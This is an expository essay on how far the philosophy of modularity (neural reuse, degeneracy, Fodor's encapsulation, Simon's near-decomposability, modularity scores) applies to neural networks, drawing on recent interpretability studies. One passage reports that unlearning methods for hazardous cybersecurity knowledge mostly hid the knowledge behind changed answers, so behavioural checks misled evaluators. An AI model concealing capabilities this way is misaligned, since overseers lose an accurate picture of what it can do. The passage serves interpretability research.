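The cognitive scientist Michael Anderson made reuse into a general theory of the brain. In a 2010 review, *Neural reuse*, he collected evidence that individual brain regions routinely take part in very different tasks, and argued that tasks differ more in how they combine regions than in which regions they use. If the theory is right, an ability that evolved late should use more widely scattered regions, because it had more existing parts to draw on. Anderson found this pattern when he compared language with vision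 and attention.

Brain injuries sometimes remove one ability and leave another intact, which is puzzling if regions are shared so widely. The philosopher John Zerilli proposed in 2019 that the brain holds redundant copies of reused parts, so an injury can destroy the copy one ability relies on and leave another copy working. In 2017, he had argued against defending modularity by calling any network of shared parts a "system" module, because "module" then loses most of its meaning.

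### Reuse and degeneracy

The mapping can fail because one structure has many functions or because one function involves many structures. The table shows both failures in an invented network with four components.

| Function | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing brackets | necessary | – | – | – |
| Recognising French | – | necessary | – | – |
| Recognising legal language | – | necessary | – | – |
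| Recalling capital cities | – | – | sufficient alone | sufficient alone |

The mapping for the whole network would be one-to-one if every row and every column had exactly one entry. Component P and the closing of brackets meet this condition. Component Q does not, because it serves two functions, as a polysemantic neuron does. The recall of capitals does not meet it either, because R and S can each perform it.

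In 2001, the biologists Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally named this second pattern degeneracy, meaning the ability of structurally different parts to perform the same function. They distinguished it from redundancy, in which the parts are identical copies. One of their examples is the genetic code, in which different triplets of DNA letters can specify the same amino acid. Depth perception also seems partly degenerate. Woodward and Cowie note that at least partly distinct mechanisms process its cues. A person who closes one eye can no longer judge depth by comparing the two eyes' images, but can still see that one object covers another.

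A function can also involve many structures because it needs all of them. Face recognition draws on the fusiform gyrus, the hippocampus, the amygdala and at least three other areas, but this alone does not make it degenerate. Ablation can distinguish this case from degeneracy, because removing one necessary part stops the function, whereas removing either R or S from the invented network does not.

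### Polysemantic neurons and the superposition account

Polysemantic neurons are the best-known violation of one-to-one mapping between function and structure in artificial networks. If superposition causes them, a neuron may represent almost any combination of features that rarely occur together, and interpreting neurons one at a time would not work.

Many researchers therefore switched to learned units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a much larger learned set. A transcoder approximates a feed-forward sublayer's whole calculation, using a few active features to predict the output from the input. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic still describe neurons as polysemantic, and add that even perfect features would communicate through a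 residual stream with too few dimensions. This could create interference weights, their term for feature-to-feature connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the field had misread its evidence. Its author, Cammarata, works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped to produce some of that evidence. In one famous example, a car feature in the image classifier InceptionV1 seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer had been interpretable, but 99–100% of them were after improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data.

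This comparison is hard to reconcile with the superposition account, because the neurons stopped mixing unrelated things even though the network was no larger. Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network over a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions did not mix unrelated things either, but their neurons were coarser. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for all cars where a larger one had several for different kinds. These findings depend on a judgement of what counts as interpretable, and they may not apply to language models, since the networks were image classifiers.

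For language models, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Neurons in many current models multiply two quantities,

a = σ(g) × u,

where g and u are two different weighted sums of the input, and σ is a function that stays near zero when g is strongly negative. The activation a can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative, depending on the sign of u. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that the two poles respond to input directions that are roughly at right angles, and write opposite vectors to the residual stream. An estimate that 90% of poles have one main job is thus compatible with many neurons having two.

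Cammarata thinks much of the remaining polysemanticity comes from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts responding to things related to those it already detects as training proceeds. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If this is right, the things a neuron detects are related through its training history, and researchers may be able to explain why they are grouped together. Researchers would still have to choose whether to count this neuron as having one function or three.

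### Testing neurons as units

In Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the claim on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass through the model raised the loss (the error in predicting text) by only 2.9%. They also traced which earlier parts of the model drive each neuron and which later parts use its output, then grouped the neuron's firings into "modes" according to these circuits. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

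For the third test, AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron. Using the description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. When the neuron was ablated, simulating its strong activations from the description recovered 73% of the restorable damage. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

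The simulation result is the most informative of these about function, because it links the description to what the model loses without the neuron. The detection test is easier to pass. If a neuron responds to legal French, a description that mentions only French might distinguish the text that activates it from random text almost as well as the correct description, and exposing the mistake would require passages of ordinary French. The sparsity result addresses a different question, because a neuron can fire strongly on very few tokens and still do so for unrelated reasons.

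inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 models. The researchers allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and counted how many neurons each model had to keep per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. Tigges and colleagues had also left the model's shared expert untouched. Once inneratom-ai counted that expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under the original rule, instead of 7.8%.

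A prediction that takes 286,000 neurons could involve many small functions with one neuron each, or a few functions spread over thousands of neurons. Because the count fits both possibilities, it weakens the claim that single neurons have single jobs less than the claim that large models are easy to read. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) questions whether the results for either claim would hold on unusual texts, such as gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt.

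Evidence from outside Goodfire partly supports the case for neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with the features of 13 publicly available transcoders. Many features had nearly the same input and output directions as a single neuron, and these features accounted for around half of all feature activity in late layers.

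In the same comparison, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the texts that most strongly activated a neuron were about as distinctive as those for a transcoder feature. Over the full range of activations, the neurons' texts were noticeably less distinctive. Neurons were also poor detectors of particular two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature for a phrase fired on it in 75.6% of cases, and the best neuron in almost none. So a neuron may have one function at high activation and several at low activation, and some narrow functions may have no dedicated neuron.

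Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied neurons' outputs instead of the inputs that make them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, but the neuron adds the token "John" both times. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

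Superposition may occur elsewhere in the model even if the MLP neurons are mostly free of it. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. She doesn't expect it among the neurons, partly because superposition in both places would cause too much interference.

Replacing neurons with directions doesn't guarantee a one-to-one mapping either. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector, a direction added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Adding it at four different strengths steered the model on four different tasks. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered one task but steered an unrelated third task when added together. Hewitt optimised the vectors to have these effects, so they may not resemble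 the directions a model uses on its own. But they show that steering one task with a direction is weak evidence that the direction has only that function.

### Locating a fact and editing it

If each fact had its own place in a model, then finding the place should help someone who wants to change the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with 28 layers. They used 652 facts that the model could complete correctly, and located each one with a method called causal tracing:

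1. The model completes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the researcher records the probability of the right answer. In one example, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923.
2. The researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", and the probability drops to 0.001.
3. The researcher runs the noisy prompt again, but restores the original output of a few neighbouring feed-forward sublayers for one token.
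4. The tracing effect is the fraction of the lost probability that returns. If the probability rose to 0.462, the effect would be (0.462 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001), or 0.5.

A large effect suggests that those layers carry information about the fact. Hase and colleagues edited facts mainly with ROME, which changes one weight matrix in one layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in that answer's probability it achieved.

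The tracing effect barely helped predict edit success. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME edits are usually made, the tracing effect and edit success had a slightly negative correlation (−0.13). Edits at that layer worked almost perfectly on average, even though tracing located many facts in other layers.

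Injecting a new fact might be a different problem from finding an old one, so Hase and colleagues also tried erasing and strengthening existing facts. They used three other editing methods as well. The tracing effect explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variance. It explained the most when the editing task copied the tracing set-up, including its noise, but even then the choice of layer mattered far more. The results held on a second model, GPT-2 XL, and a second dataset.

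Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. This resembles degeneracy but is not quite the same, because successful edits at many layers show that training can make any of them override the model's answer, not that several of them already held the fact. The results also do not show that tracing is wrong about where the information is, since the layers that carry a fact may differ from those where an edit can change the answer.

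Later work suggests that facts can be spread across many neurons and still be readable. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and that those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for building, without training, a feed-forward sublayer that stores a chosen list of facts and allows them to be edited later. A distributed store can therefore be fully understood and editable, at least when someone has built it by hand.

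Changing a model's outputs also doesn't prove that its stored knowledge has changed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Someone who looked only at the models' answers would have concluded that the training had destroyed the part of the model that stored the knowledge.

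### Choosing the units and the functions

An investigator can make the invented network with components P to S pass the test just by regrouping its functions and components. If French and legal language count as one function, "recognising the type of text", Q has a single function. If R and S count as one component, the recall of capitals has a single structure. Continued merging ends with one function, everything the network does, and one structure, the whole network. The investigator can also split Q into two units, "Q on French texts" and "Q on legal texts", with one function each.

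Researchers have to make the same choices in real studies. The "John" neuron has two functions if the list of functions contains "recall the names of programs" and "recall the authors of scripture", but one if it contains "write John". Counting each pole of a neuron separately, or counting only strong activations, also makes it more likely that a unit will have a single function. The same choices arise for larger units, because functions that share neurons may have separate subspaces, and one expert in an MoE layer may respond to unrelated things.

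These choices are all legitimate, but an investigator who makes them after seeing the results can nearly always find a mapping. The simplest safeguard is to fix the units, the list of functions and the activation threshold using one set of texts, then test the resulting mapping on another set that includes near misses and unfamiliar material.

The list of functions can't be fixed permanently, however, because evidence about structure sometimes shows that the list is wrong. Woodward and Cowie describe the patient H.M., who lost much of both temporal lobes to surgery. He could still remember much of his earlier life and hold new information for a few seconds, but he formed no new long-term memories. His case gave psychologists good reason to split "memory" into several functions. The split also let them make predictions about other patients, so it was more than a redescription of his case.

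An investigator also needs to know how easily the procedure finds a mapping where none exists. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) reviews evidence that common interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights. It recommends testing each finding against explicit alternative hypotheses. For a claim about neurons, this could mean running the same pipeline on a random network and on random directions in the trained one.

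Another check is whether the same features reappear when the search is repeated. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders more than once on the same layer of the same model, with different random starting points. When each transcoder had about 32,000 features, about 94% of the features that matched a neuron reappeared in another run, compared with about 9% of the others. With a million features, the figures were roughly 91% and 1%. Most features that didn't match a neuron therefore depended on the run, even though many looked interpretable. The comparison does not show that a separately trained language model would have the same neurons, because all the transcoders were trained on one model.

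Ablations should test the mapping in both directions. Removing a unit and measuring functions outside the original list can reveal other functions of that unit, and removing other units can reveal whether a second structure supports the same function. Tigges and colleagues' simulations partly test whether a neuron has other functions, since they compare a description of the neuron with the damage from losing it. They do not test whether other structures support the same function, because a neuron with one clear function may share it with many others.

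## Informational encapsulation

A part of a system is informationally encapsulated if it does not need information from elsewhere in the system to perform its function. A part with exactly one function can still fail this test, which comes from Jerry Fodor's account of the mind.

### Fodor's nine features

Fodor thought that the systems for perception and language are modular, and that the systems for reasoning and forming beliefs are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists nine features of his modules. A module deals with a narrow subject matter, runs automatically, and takes about half a second or less. The rest of the mind has little access to its intermediate steps. It is informationally encapsulated, and its outputs are "shallow", which roughly means that they take little computation and are not very specific. It has its own neural circuitry, breaks down in characteristic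 ways, and develops on a characteristic schedule. A system counts as modular if it has most of these features to an appreciable degree.

Encapsulation is the most important feature of modularity because it helps explain several of the others. A system that uses little information needs less computation to produce its outputs, so it can be fast. If the system has no access to a person's goals, the person can't switch it off just by wanting to.

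The standard illustration is the Müller-Lyer illusion. Two lines have the same length, but the one with arrowheads pointing inwards looks longer than the one with arrowheads pointing outwards. Someone who measures the lines and learns that they are equal still sees them as unequal. The person has the information that would correct the error, but the visual system does not use it.

Adults in Western cultures are more susceptible to the illusion than other adults, and some hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari are nearly immune. McCauley and Henrich infer that years of experience can change how the visual system handles the lines, even if no belief can change it while someone is looking at them. Similarly, one part of an artificial network can influence another during training, during use, or both.

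### What gets in and what gets out

Encapsulation restricts the information that flows into a part, while inaccessibility restricts what flows out. For example, the analysis of sounds and grammar in speech is inaccessible because listeners are aware of what the speaker meant but not of the analysis that led to the meaning. Woodward and Cowie conflate the two when they define an encapsulated module as one whose processing is neither accessible to other parts of the mind nor influenced by them.

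A system can be encapsulated without being inaccessible, or the reverse. A calculator that displays every step of a sum is accessible, but it is still encapsulated if it uses only the numbers typed in and its own rules. The feed-forward sublayer of a transformer is largely inaccessible to later layers, because they receive only its output and not the activity of its hidden neurons. But it is not encapsulated, because it receives everything in the token's vector, including whatever earlier layers have added.

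### A weaker version for reasoning

Fodor argued that reasoning is not modular, since any piece of knowledge might be relevant to any belief. As he put it, "in principle, our botany constrains our astronomy". A system that forms beliefs therefore needs access to everything the person knows, which an encapsulated system lacks.

Peter Carruthers thinks that much of reasoning is modular, so he needed a weaker notion of encapsulation. *Moderately Massive Modularity* argues that encapsulation concerns the stored information a module can consult while processing its inputs, not which inputs it accepts. Modules can range from fully encapsulated, able to consult none of the person's beliefs, to radically unencapsulated, able to consult all of them. In 2006 he named two versions of encapsulation. A system has narrow-scope encapsulation, which is Fodor's kind, if it can draw on no outside information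 during processing, and wide-scope encapsulation if it can draw on only some.

Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) give programming languages as a concrete case of informational encapsulation in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*. The compiler for SQL, a database search language, is the program that carries out the searches. It contains efficient methods for sorting and filtering but no facts about apartments. To find the ten cheapest two-bedroom apartments near a station, a programmer has to supply a table of apartments and a function that computes walking distance. Chandra and colleagues think human reasoning about other minds could work the same way. Their own language, memo, has built-in rules for how agents with beliefs and desires choose their actions, but facts about walls and distances have to come from outside the language. They connected memo to a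 physics simulator whose developers had never been in contact with memo's. The combined program inferred from an agent's jump that a hidden wall was in the way.

Wide-scope encapsulation may still be too weak to be very useful. Carruthers wants it because a system that had to search everything a person knows would never finish. But the philosopher Richard Samuels pointed out that a system can have access to a whole database without searching all of it. The computation stays manageable as long as the system uses a limited amount of information each time, even if all the information is within its reach. Wilson (2008), in *The Drink You Have When You're Not Having a Drink*, objects that a thesis of massive modularity must at least mean that the mind's parts are relatively specialised in subject matter and relatively encapsulated. Otherwise the thesis is only that the mind has many parts. Carruthers,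 in *Massively Modular Models of Mind*, accepts that modules need not be encapsulated.

Almost any program meets the definition of wide-scope encapsulation, since it uses some outside information but not all of it. The SQL compiler is a better example of a module than this definition suggests, because outside facts enter only where the programmer supplies them, in a form the language specifies. An engineer can therefore check the sorting method without knowing what the database is about.

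### When an influence counts as an input

Defenders of encapsulation have to separate a module's inputs, which it may use freely, from other influences on its processing. This is difficult even for V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual signals. V1 often works in relative isolation, but there is evidence that attention, which involves other regions, can alter its processing. So V1 might be encapsulated only during tasks that don't involve attention. Woodward and Cowie ask whether it would then contain two modules.

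Carruthers replied privately to Woodward and Cowie that attention should count as an input to V1, which would leave V1 encapsulated. They answered that if any outside influence may be relabeled as an input, everything is encapsulated and the notion is vacuous. The choice of labels also determines how many of the macaque's 32 heavily linked visual areas are encapsulated. All of them are if every link carries inputs, but hardly any are if links from other visual areas count as interference.

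A part's inputs are best defined by its function, before anyone looks at what influences it. This prevents some influences from being relabelled as inputs. In the McGurk effect, people who hear "ba" while watching a mouth say "ga" report hearing "da". Both the sound and the sight can plausibly count as inputs, because a system for recognising speech has good reason to use the speaker's lips. In the double flash illusion, people who are shown one flash while hearing two beeps report seeing two flashes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no plausible specialised system would take both the flash and the beeps as inputs, so this illusion is better evidence against encapsulation than the McGurk effect.

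The reply does not settle whether V1 is encapsulated. If V1's function is to detect edges, attention is an outside influence, but if its function is to detect edges in the places that matter to the animal, attention is an input. Investigators can still disagree about a part's function, but once they have specified it, an experiment can show that the part is not encapsulated, so the claim that it is encapsulated is not vacuous.

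An experiment on speech illustrates such a test. Listeners heard two sentences that differed only in their last word, each containing "*eel", a word with its first sound missing. They perceived "wheel" when the last word was "axle" and "peel" when it was "orange", so the process that fills in the missing sound is sensitive to context. If its function is to identify words from their sounds alone, it is not encapsulated.

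### Measuring encapsulation in a network

Philosophers of language models have mostly worked on other questions. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) surveys the field under headings that range from syntax to consciousness, none of which is modularity. Chandra and colleagues use a language model in a modular system, where it serves as the store of general knowledge, writes programs in memo, and supplies them with facts. The encapsulated part is memo, which people wrote by hand, so their work leaves open whether a language model has encapsulated parts of its own.

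Fodor's definition of encapsulation is too easy for a network to satisfy. A feed-forward sublayer computes its output only from its input vector and its own weights. If the whole vector counts as input, every sublayer of every transformer is encapsulated. The definition is therefore vacuous unless an investigator specifies which information in the vector the function requires.

Suppose r is the information that a part's function requires, s is everything else in its input, and f(r, s) is its output. The part is encapsulated if changing s alone never changes f. Woodward and Cowie ask for a measure of degree, and one candidate is the leakage

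L = (average variance of f while r is held fixed) / (total variance of f).

L is 0 for a perfectly encapsulated part and approaches 1 as the required information accounts for less of the output. For example, suppose a part's function is to signal whether the subject of a sentence is plural (r = 1) or singular (r = −1). The text is in French (s = 1) or English (s = −1), all four combinations are equally common, and the part's output is r + 0.5s. With r fixed, the output varies only with the language, and its variance is 0.25. The total variance is 1.25, so L is 0.2: a fifth of the variation comes from information the function does not need.

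If the investigator later counted the language as an input too, L would fall to 0 even though the network hadn't changed. L also depends on the texts used. If the part is never given French, L won't reflect any effect French would have on it. Computing L for a real model also requires changing s in the activation vector without changing r, which is hard if the two overlap.

### Restricted inputs, private parameters and private learning signals

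People who call part of a network self-contained may have any of three properties in mind:

- The part has restricted inputs if it receives only the information its function requires, or if its output depends on nothing else.
- It has private parameters if no other part uses its weights.
- It has a private learning signal if the error that adjusts its weights in training does not depend on what other parts do.

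Only the first is encapsulation in Fodor's sense. The table applies all three to some common designs.

| Part | Restricted inputs | Private parameters | Private learning signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward sublayer of a dense transformer | No, it receives the token's whole vector | Yes, but they serve every token and task | No |
| Expert in an MoE layer | No, it receives the token's whole vector | Yes, and they serve only the tokens sent to it | Partly |
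| Separate branch with its own input and its own training error | Yes, if that input contains only what its function requires | Yes | Yes |
| Recurrent independent mechanism | Partly, because it has to compete for input | Yes | Partly |

A transformer layer's inputs are almost unrestricted. Because attention moves information between tokens, by the middle of the model one token's vector can contain information from anywhere in the preceding text. The next sublayer can read all of it, although training may have led it to ignore most of it. An attention head reads from fewer dimensions, but this limit does not determine what information earlier layers put in them.

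An expert in an MoE layer is no more restricted in its input than a dense sublayer, since both receive the same vector. However, the expert has its own weights, and its learning signal is partly private because it learns only from the tokens that the router sends it. The error on those tokens also depends on the other chosen experts. In a simplified case, two experts contribute 4 and 3 to an output that should be 10. The error of 3 pushes both contributions upwards. If the second expert had contributed 6, there would have been no error, and the first would have learned nothing from this token.

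Separate branches come closest to having all three properties. For example, Béna and Goodman trained two groups of neurons that each received their own digit, although a few connections ran between the groups. Even branches with no connections between them can influence each other's training if a single error, computed from their combined output, adjusts both. To avoid this, each branch needs its own target.

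Goyal and colleagues proposed recurrent independent mechanisms in 2021. Gendron, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Learn Independent Causal Mechanisms?*, describe them as an attempt to learn independent mechanisms that model how physical objects move. The network consists of several small recurrent modules, each with its own weights and its own state, which it carries from one time step to the next. At every step the modules compete for the input:

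1. Each module computes how much attention it would give to the current input and how much to a blank alternative.
2. The few modules that attend most to the real input win and update their states with it. The others keep their states as they were.
3. The winners can then read selected information from the states of all the modules, including the losers.

The competition limits when a module receives input, but does not guarantee that the module receives only what one function needs. Because of the third step, the modules also lack narrow-scope encapsulation. They fit Carruthers's wide-scope version better, since each can take a little information from the others but seldom takes much. All the modules learn from the error on the same task.

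### Keeping the learning signals apart

Gendron and colleagues built a language model in which they could check for private learning signals. The model consists of a router, several specialist modules, and a general module that is always active. Each module is a pretrained language model. The router groups texts by similarity and assigns each group to a specialist. Every specialist receives the text, but the system multiplies the outputs of the unchosen ones by zero.

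They state independence as a condition on interventions. If H_R is the router's internal representation and H_S a specialist's, the router is independent of the specialist when

P(H_R | do(H_S)) = P(H_R),

where do(H_S) means forcing the specialist's representation to take some value. The router satisfies this condition, because it receives no information from the specialists and has a training error of its own.

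The specialists do not meet the corresponding condition with respect to one another, even though only one is active at a time. Suppose one specialist handles the first text and another handles the second. The first specialist's output affects the error on the first text, and that error adjusts the general module. The general module's output then affects the error on the second text, and that error adjusts the second specialist, so the first specialist influences the second without any direct connection between them.

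Gendron and colleagues responded by penalizing the mutual information between the general module and the specialists, which measures how much the output of one reveals about the output of the other. The mutual information fell close to zero after about 50 training steps. They argue that if it is exactly zero, the modules are independent. But two modules can have statistically unrelated outputs even though training adjusted both using the same error. All the modules also began as pretrained models, so any independence between them is limited to the later training. Gendron and colleagues conclude that the modules continue to rely partly on general mechanisms from pretraining.

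### Disruptable parts and encapsulated parts

A part of a network can be independently disruptable without being encapsulated, because disruptability depends on whether other parts rely on its output, while encapsulation depends on what information it receives. Suppose one part converts prices from dollars to euros, using an exchange rate that another part stores and also uses to answer questions about currencies. Ablating the converter stops the conversions and nothing else, so it is independently disruptable. But it is not encapsulated, because it uses a rate stored elsewhere. If that rate changes from 0.9 to 0.8, the converter turns 100 dollars into 80 euros instead of 90.

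A language model's embedding table is perfectly encapsulated, because the vector it assigns to each token depends, during use, only on which token it is. But removing the table would leave every later layer without information about the text, so it cannot be disabled while the model's other functions continue.

Ablations alone can't establish encapsulation. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) identified the neurons that mattered most for tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Disabling the neurons for one task lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain, but by only 2.5% on tasks in other domains. This is good evidence that the groups can be disrupted separately. However, neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers,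 and neurons in the same sublayer receive the same input vector, whatever their domain. Testing whether the neurons for physical reasoning are encapsulated would require keeping the physical facts in a problem fixed, varying its wording or social content, and checking whether the neurons' activity changed.

### Understanding a part alone

Fodor thought that science makes progress where it can isolate relatively simple subsystems that behave in isolation much as they do within the larger system. Restricted inputs contribute most to making one part of a trained network possible to study this way. If a part's output depends on two yes-or-no facts, a researcher can test all four combinations, but if it might depend on 20, there are more than a million. Restricted inputs limit the conditions under which a researcher has to study the part, though they do not guarantee that its calculation is simple.

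Because an expert in an MoE model has private parameters, a researcher can copy it out and run it on any vector. But the researcher cannot tell from the copy alone which vectors the expert receives in the full model, or what the information in them means. Both depend on the earlier layers, and the router also helps determine which ones it receives. SQL, by contrast, specifies what the programmer has to give the compiler.

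A private learning signal makes no difference to what a finished network computes, but it can affect whether a part's work makes sense on its own. In the example of two experts whose outputs should add up to 10, the first might learn to contribute 4 because the second always contributes 6. A researcher who examined only the first expert could measure the 4 exactly without knowing that it makes up for the second expert's shortfall.

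## Clustered wiring and independent change

Two experts whose outputs must add up to 10 cannot change independently, because whenever training alters one, the other has to adjust. The test of independent evolvability checks for this kind of dependence. Long before large neural networks existed, the economist Herbert Simon argued that complex systems need parts that can form separately.

### Simon's watchmakers

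In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who build watches of 1,000 parts and often have to stop to answer the phone. If Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora joins parts into units of ten, then joins ten of these units into a larger one, and ten of the larger ones into a watch. When Hora is interrupted, he loses only the unit he is assembling.

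Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption while either of them adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch only after 1,000 undisturbed additions in a row, and the probability of that is 0.99^1000, or about 4 in 100,000. Hora has to complete 111 units per watch (100 small ones, 10 larger ones and the watch itself), but each attempt succeeds with probability 0.99^10, or about 90%. Simon estimated how much longer Tempus takes as

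(1/111) × (100/5) × (0.99^10 / 0.99^1000) ≈ 4,000,

where 100 and 5 are the average numbers of parts that Tempus and Hora lose in an interruption. This is about twice the correct value. It charges Hora five parts per attempt, although nine attempts in ten succeed and use all ten parts. The expected number of additions per watch is about 2.3 million for Tempus and 1,170 for Hora, a ratio of about 2,000.

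Simon argued that complex forms evolve much faster if there are stable intermediate forms, and that this requires no designer. He did not take the number seriously as an estimate for biology. The story is about building a watch, though, and Hora's method doesn't guarantee that anyone could later improve one unit without altering the others.

His example of a safe is closer to independent change. The safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a thief who tries combinations at random needs fifty billion billion attempts on average. If a defect makes each dial click at its correct setting, the thief needs only about 500 attempts (10 × 50). The thief can now set one dial without disturbing the dials that are already right.

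### Nearly decomposable systems

Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. He described a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between rooms, and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Suppose one room has cubicles at 10 and 20 degrees, and an identical room next door has cubicles at 30 and 40. Within hours, the first room settles at about 15 degrees and the second at about 35, and days later both are close to 25.

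The example illustrates two general properties. In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends only on their aggregate behavior, so after the first few hours one thermometer per room is enough to predict how the building's temperatures will change. The second property would help people interpret a neural network, because they could replace a record of every neuron with a short summary of each part.

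Near-decomposability is weaker than encapsulation, since heat from each cubicle eventually reaches all the others. It also depends on how long the system is observed. The building's two rooms are nearly independent over an afternoon but behave as one uniform space over a week.

### Genes, traits and weights

*Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability* (Wagner and Altenberg, 1996) defines evolvability as a genome's ability to produce adaptive variants. Some systems mutate but lack this ability. In 1959, Friedberg tried to evolve computer programs by mutating their code and selecting the best, but the mutations effectively randomised what the programs did, so selection had nothing to build on.

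Whether small improvements can accumulate depends on how genes map onto traits. Wagner and Altenberg call this map modular if pleiotropic genes, which affect several traits, mainly affect traits that serve the same function. In their illustration, three genes act mainly on four traits that serve one function, and three other genes act mainly on three traits that serve another. Selection can then improve the first function with little risk of undoing the second. The fruit fly gene *eyeless* is a real example. When experimenters activated it in the wrong tissues, complete eyes that responded to light grew on the flies' wings, legs and antennae. The eyes grew in new places with their parts still arranged normally.

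In mosaic evolution, selection changes one or a few traits while the rest stay the same. Traits are connected if selection cannot change them separately, as may be true of the brain regions that Finlay and Darlington found to change in size together. Wagner and Altenberg suggest that mosaic selection could itself produce modular maps, by favouring genes that suppress the links between traits under pressure to change and those under pressure to stay the same. They add that the process is slow and that nobody knows whether its conditions occur in nature.

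In a neural network, weights correspond to genes and abilities to traits. A researcher can always train the weights of one part and freeze the rest, so the test of independent evolvability is trivial when applied to weights. It is informative only when applied to functions, where a network passes if training can change what it does on one task without affecting its performance on others. Networks often fail this test through catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities during training on new ones, which Salatiello counts among the typical weaknesses of current AI systems. Model editing attempts independent change on a very small scale by trying to change one answer and no others. Sun and Guyon think model editing is impossible unless the task divides into disentangled sub-tasks.

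Simon's argument about speed applies less well to neural networks. Evolution depends on beneficial mutations arising by chance, whereas gradient descent, the usual training method, calculates for every weight at once which direction of change would reduce the error. But functions can still interfere with each other. If a weight serves two functions and the training data exercise only one, training will move the weight to suit that one.

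Separate wiring doesn't guarantee independent change either. Some networks compare two photographs by running each through its own copy of the same subnetwork. No connection runs between the copies, but they share their weights, so training changes both in the same way.

### Scoring the clusters

The standard measure of clustered wiring is the modularity score Q, which the physicists Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced in 2004. For a network with m connections and a proposed division into groups,

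Q = Σ [ L_c / m − (k_c / 2m)² ],

where the sum runs over the groups. L_c is the number of connections inside group c, and k_c is the number of connection ends at its nodes, so a connection inside the group counts twice. The first term is the share of connections that fall inside the group. The second is the share one would expect there if the same nodes, each with the same number of connections, were joined at random.

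Take six nodes that form two triangles, 1–2–3 and 4–5–6, with one connection between nodes 3 and 4. There are seven connections. Each triangle has three connections inside it and seven connection ends, so it contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or about 0.18, and Q is about 0.36. Other divisions of the same network score lower:

| Division | Connections inside groups | Q |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} | 6 of 7 | 0.36 |
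| {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6} | 5 of 7 | 0.12 |
| All six nodes in one group | 7 of 7 | 0 |

A network's Q usually means the score of the best division a search can find. Béna and Goodman note that the maximum for g groups of equal size is 1 − 1/g, so cutting the connection between the triangles would raise Q only to 0.5. A score of 0.4 is therefore close to the maximum for two groups but far below the maximum of 0.9 for ten.

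### Two ways to evolve clusters

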